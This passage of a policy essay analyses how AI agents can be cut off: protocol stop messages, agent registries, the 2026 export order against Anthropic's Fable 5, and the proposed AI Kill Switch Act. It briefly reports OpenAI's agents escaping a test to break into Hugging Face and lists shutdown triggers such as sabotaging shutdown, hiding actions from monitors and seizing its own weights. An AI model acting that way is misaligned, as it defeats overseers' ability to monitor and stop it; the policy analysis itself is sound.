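The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and the right side is its total cost for inference, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. One agent described in the paper made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. At that rate it would make about $870 a month, which is within the $730 to $1,460 a month it costs to rent a chip for a small open-weight model, before other expenses.

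Agents' payments are mostly tiny so far. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents. The average buyer spent about $38, though a few may have spent far more.

Several companies could still refuse an automaton:

- **Conway** could reject its wallet or shut down its server.
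- **Anthropic** could cut off Conway's supply of Claude. That would stop every automaton using Claude, but they could switch to Kimi.
- **A payment facilitator**, which submits the signed payment to the blockchain, could decline to do so. Jin and colleagues found 21 of them on Base, so the seller might use another.
- **Circle**, which issues the stablecoin USDC, could freeze the coins in the wallet.

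*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise argues that a wallet lets an agent pay automatically but doesn't make it independent, because people can still shut down its model or servers. But refusing payments from a wallet is weaker than banning a verified customer, since anyone can create a new wallet in seconds. If the agent moves its money from the old wallet to the new one, the blockchain shows the transfer, so a seller that checks can refuse the new wallet too.

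### Does an agent have to obey a stop message?

The protocols already have messages for cancelling work, but these give the sender little power.

| Protocol | Who can cancel | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The client that sent the request | It should stop, but may ignore the message if the request can't be cancelled |
| A2A | A client with access to the task | It tries to cancel, with no guarantee of success |
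| Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents | Either side | It may return an error or a partial result |

The Model Context Protocol's strongest rule on cancellation applies when a client closes its web connection. The tool's server must treat this as a cancellation, but the protocol says only that it "should" then stop work, and in technical standards "should" allows exceptions. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, which documents the Ruby version, explains that the software doesn't force a tool to stop, so a long-running tool has to check for cancellations itself. In A2A, an agent might not support cancellation at all. A sample agent in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* responds to every cancellation request with the error "cancel not supported".

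Each of these messages also applies to only one task, so an agent that obeys can immediately accept another. In MCP and A2A, a victim, the police or a model provider normally can't send the message, because none of them is the client. None of these three standards requires an agent to obey a stop order from outside. A future version could require this, and developers of the official software would probably comply, but a hostile operator could remove that code from their own copy.

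The owner of a tool can refuse an agent's requests, and unlike a model provider's refusal, this still works after the agent changes models. MCP requests sent over the web now name the tool in a header, so a company's gateway can block every request to, say, a payment tool without reading the rest of the request. The company can also revoke the agent's credentials. The café's supplier could lock out an agent that keeps placing wrong orders, whether it runs on Claude, Kimi or a model on the café owner's laptop.

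### Identifiers and revocation

To revoke an agent's access at many services at once, those services need a way to recognise it. Current standards offer three partial solutions.

A2A version 1.0 added signed Agent Cards. The agent's publisher signs the card with a private key, and other agents can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. A valid signature doesn't mean the agent behaves well. A publisher could withdraw its key to disown an agent, but this would affect only clients that check signatures, and Google Cloud's list doesn't mark the signature as required.

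MCP is moving towards client metadata documents, which identify the software making a request by a web address. A tool's owner could use that address to block a faulty product, but this would block everyone who uses the product.

The third, ERC-8004, records agents' identities on a blockchain, along with feedback from others who have dealt with them. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains in early August. Nearly 62% were on BNB Smart Chain, which had only about one feedback record for every 20 identities, compared with about ten per identity on Base. The total is therefore a poor guide to the number of working agents, like Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations.

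Identifiers could also help model providers cut off agents more precisely. If HubSpot included a separate identifier for each agent in its requests to OpenAI, OpenAI could refuse one harmful agent and keep serving the rest. OpenAI would have to trust HubSpot to label its agents honestly, which is reasonable for an established company but not for a reseller that caters to criminals.

### Who could remove an agent from a registry?

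If one organisation ran a registry of agents, it could suspend an agent quickly and restore it if the suspension was a mistake. Its decisions could affect agents on any model, including models run locally, if tools and other agents refused to deal with suspended agents. That would give it wider reach than any single model provider. But a government could order it to remove an agent, and companies that helped run the registry might be tempted to exclude competitors' agents.

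On a blockchain, many computers keep the same record, and the registry's code determines who can change it. No company can remove an agent unless the code allows it. But each service that reads the registry decides which identities to accept, so these services hold much of the power to exclude agents. A bank might refuse any agent with bad feedback, while a seller of spam tools might accept them all. A government could order the bank to refuse an agent, but it would have to repeat the order for every other service. Dividing control this way makes abuse by a central operator harder, but it also makes an urgent stop slower and less complete.

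With either kind of registry, a banned operator may be able to register again under a new name unless the registry checks identities or requires a deposit. A simple registry might be enough for an agent that does harm by mistake, because the agent's owner has little reason to hide. It would help against a fraudster mainly at services willing to turn away every agent they can't identify.

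## Who may order a cut-off, and what does relying on one cost?

Model providers mostly decide for themselves when to cut off a customer. They write the terms of service and judge whether somebody has broken them, and *Beyond Training* noted that Anthropic had documented no appeal process. Governments that want a cut-off have had to use laws written for other purposes. When the US government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used export-control law. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the country has no trusted, standard way to assess the security risks of advanced models and no proportionate remedy when somebody finds a problem.

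### The legal basis of the June order

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this one was unprecedentedly broad. It covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they were.

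Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes Commerce's legal basis as novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to people from everywhere. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if that provision covers Fable 5, it isn't clear that answering a prompt is an export.

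US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's replies, not its weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to the essay, that argument would probably fail, because the same rule exempts compiled programs even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

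Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority more plausible. A model's reply could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build something the rules already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous replies, but to block every reply, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't reach that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

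### What the government and Anthropic wanted

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a different reason for the controls, officials' fear that China had gained access to Mythos.

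A source close to Anthropic disputes much of this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The source says officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute, and the letter contained no specifics that outsiders could check.

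In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It objected to recalling models over narrow weaknesses in their safeguards, arguing that every provider's safeguards have such weaknesses and that applying this standard would halt nearly all new releases.

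Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a process modelled on aviation safety. Independent testers would assess the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

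By October the administration was still relying on powers created for other purposes. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Officials can also simply ask a company to restrict a model, as they did when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

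### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would replace some of this improvisation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23.

The bill applies to companies that sell online access to a very large AI system and that, together with their affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would presumably qualify, and so might a big reseller, because the bill includes companies whose own products incorporate such a system. Most inference hosts are probably too small to qualify.

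Each of these companies would have to be able to:

- stop the system's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the whole system down

The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The ability to suspend a pattern of use could be the most valuable part for stopping agents, because it could let a provider stop every agent with the same faulty harness.

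The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of these things had happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
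- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the trigger about deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm. An agent that quietly turned off a safety log could justify an order too, although the order would have to be proportionate.

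These triggers are a much better fit for agents that go wrong than for agents that criminals use. A fraudster's agent does what its operator wants. Government lawyers could argue that the developer never intended the fraud, but a court might decide that the operator's intention was enough.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A hospital that lost service couldn't use this procedure, because it is open only to the company that received the order.

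Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of the $20 million penalty would equal a year's revenue from the system.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill gives nobody the power or duty to disable weights that other people have already downloaded, though Homeland Security could consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions. The bill also doesn't cover a person who runs a model at home or a small company with little revenue from AI.

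The bill is less clear about testing. In Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors present it as a response to both the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the awkward use of export law against Fable 5. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Coverage is also uncertain because most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and the bill defines a covered company by the technology it sells.

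The Fable 5 case fits the four triggers even less well. Researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and Anthropic knew of no resulting harm. None of the triggers clearly covers that situation, so the Secretary might have had no grounds for an order.

The House referred the bill to committee. In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still described kill switches as something lawmakers want. They warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill names the official who would decide, but it is much vaguer about what would justify an order, because the condition about unintended goals could cover a great many ordinary faults. It also doesn't say whether a shutdown would apply worldwide.

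A proposed British amendment instead concerns shutting down data centres. Turning one off would stop the open-weight models inside it as well as the hosted ones, along with any harness on the same servers. It would also cut off everything else in the building, which might include a hospital's records. A British order would reach only data centres in Britain, so a provider with servers elsewhere could keep serving the same agents from abroad. The American bill is better for targeting one company's model, but a data-centre power would be more useful if nobody knew which model was responsible.

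### Why rely on providers at all?

Providers can already cut agents off quickly. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from everyone by midnight on the day of the order. Other methods would need new technology. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Such chips could also stop local inference, but the chips already in use would keep working.

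Some critics of the June order doubt that governments can control software this way. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. These are good arguments against controlling weights that anyone can copy, but they are weaker against cutting off a hosted model, because its weights stay on known servers and every request has to go through them.

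A legal order could also coordinate a cut-off across several companies, which providers can't easily do themselves. The campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* notes that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. ControlAI wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once. If every provider received the same order, competitors wouldn't have to agree among themselves to refuse a customer, which would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty.

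### Who else loses service?

The June order was meant to keep attackers from using the models, but CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that it hurt cyber defenders. Companies can also depend on a model without realising it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns about tools that automatically adopt the latest model. A hospital whose scheduling software did this could lose the software because of a dispute it had never heard of.

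Exemptions would reduce the harm of a cut-off. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that when Commerce let some organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, it attached a list of them to its letter and exempted their foreign employees too. If officials listed hospitals and power companies in advance, those organisations could keep their access throughout a cut-off. An attacker using a hospital's stolen key would also keep access, so the provider would still have to watch the exempt accounts. Moving everyone to an earlier model would be easier, and doing so did little harm to Fable 5's users, but it would leave a dangerous agent with a model to run on.

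The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the switch itself as the danger. An attacker who took control of the switch could turn off a model that banks and hospitals need. But providers can already turn off their models, so this danger exists whether or not Congress passes the bill. A direct connection from a government office to every provider's servers would increase the danger, but the bill doesn't require one. The Secretary would send an order, and the company would carry it out.

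### Who holds the power?

A government that can switch off a company's best product has great influence over it. Anthropic had reason to worry about this in June because it was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that a federal judge found the label was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Officials may still have acted purely for security reasons, but a secret letter made that very hard to show.

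A law with standards and appeals seems safer than the current system, in which a provider can ban a customer under rules it wrote itself and Commerce can act by private letter. But the bill's safeguards are weak in the most urgent cases. The official who issued the order also hears the first appeal, and can reject it by doing nothing. An order that expired after a week unless a judge renewed it could be issued just as quickly and would be much harder to abuse.

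Other countries have even less protection. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the June order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. Americans lost the models on the same night, which supports this view. But a French company that depended on Fable 5 still lost it, because of a letter it hadn't seen from a government that French voters can't remove. Allied governments could negotiate for advance notice or for their own lists of exempt organisations. They would be wise to do this before the next emergency, since the first exemptions in June went to American organisations.

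People may also stop believing the reasons given for cut-offs. Ten days before the June order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the White House for then turning to export control, the "least answerable instrument" it had. OpenAI's decision to drop Cursor after a competitor bought it raised similar suspicions about companies. If customers come to see cut-offs as politically or commercially motivated, a rival provider may accept a dangerous operator without asking many questions.

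It would help to publish the reasons for an order, and Just Security suggests that Commerce explain what threat it is addressing and what a company must do to remove it. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that would rate ways around a model's safeguards by how much ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others could find them. A government could use a scale like this to say in advance what would trigger an order. But the government should set the threshold itself, because the companies would benefit from a high one.

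### Does using the switch weaken it?

Every cut-off gives customers a reason to prepare for the next one. Suppose that after each cut-off, 10% of the operators who still depend on hosted models set up a good alternative. After five cut-offs, 59% of the original operators would still be dependent. The 10% rate is made up, and the result probably overstates how effective cut-offs would remain, because operators with something to hide have the most reason to prepare and would tend to leave first.

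After June, Greenberg Traurig gave businesses advice of this kind, telling them to trace every tool that could call an advanced model and to prepare for possible export controls on other models. On Databricks, open-weight models' share of business tokens more than quadrupled between July and November. This fits the argument, but better and cheaper open-weight models also came out in those months, and frequent outages had already given businesses a reason to want backups. Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses still spent nearly all their API budgets with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

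Governments' reactions are harder to interpret. CEPA describes anger in Europe and gains by Chinese competitors. But complaining is much easier than leaving an American provider, which can mean replacing contracts and accepting a weaker model. If governments signed contracts paying extra for systems that can run without an American company, that would be much better evidence that the June order had changed their plans.

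Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal of the June order showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while comparable models were available elsewhere. The order did work as pressure on a provider. Before Commerce lifted it, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models. But the order probably did little to keep attackers from finding the same vulnerabilities, and it gave every Fable 5 customer a reason to look for a second supplier.

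How many customers a cut-off prompts to look for another provider depends on who notices it. An honest business won't look for one because Anthropic has banned a group of spies. Frequent, narrow bans therefore probably do little to weaken providers' ability to stop agents, while withdrawing a popular model over a disputed fault could weaken it a lot.

### Should governments restrict open-weight models to preserve the switch?

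If customers can always move to open-weight models, one way to keep cut-offs effective is to limit which weights developers may publish. One reason for limits is that nobody can recall a published model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a dangerous release, but an open-weight release can only be blocked, so the tests have to happen before publication. TechRound similarly argues that by the time a government has the legal authority to halt a deployment, the capability may already be in circulation.

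Opponents see a business motive in Amodei's plan. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* attacks it as regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting established companies from competitors, and compares it to letting the makers of new drugs design an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. Anthropic does sell hosted models and would gain from weaker competition, but that doesn't make its warnings false. The other side has interests too, since Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Open-weight models can also help defenders, as one helped Hugging Face in July.

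Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) object on practical grounds that the United States can't stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls, although it can regulate AI better at home. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so American limits would mostly bind developers who are already behind.

Blocking a model because tests show that it can help people build biological weapons is a safety measure, and it makes sense even if it only delays the danger. It is much harder to defend blocking a model to keep customers dependent on a few providers. Any cheap and capable open-weight model makes cut-offs less effective, even if it is perfectly safe, so this reason would justify restricting almost every good open-weight release. Such restrictions would also deliberately make foreign hospitals and companies more dependent on American providers, and they wouldn't work for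 long without China's cooperation. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, the best American open-weight model, operators could still have downloaded the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better.
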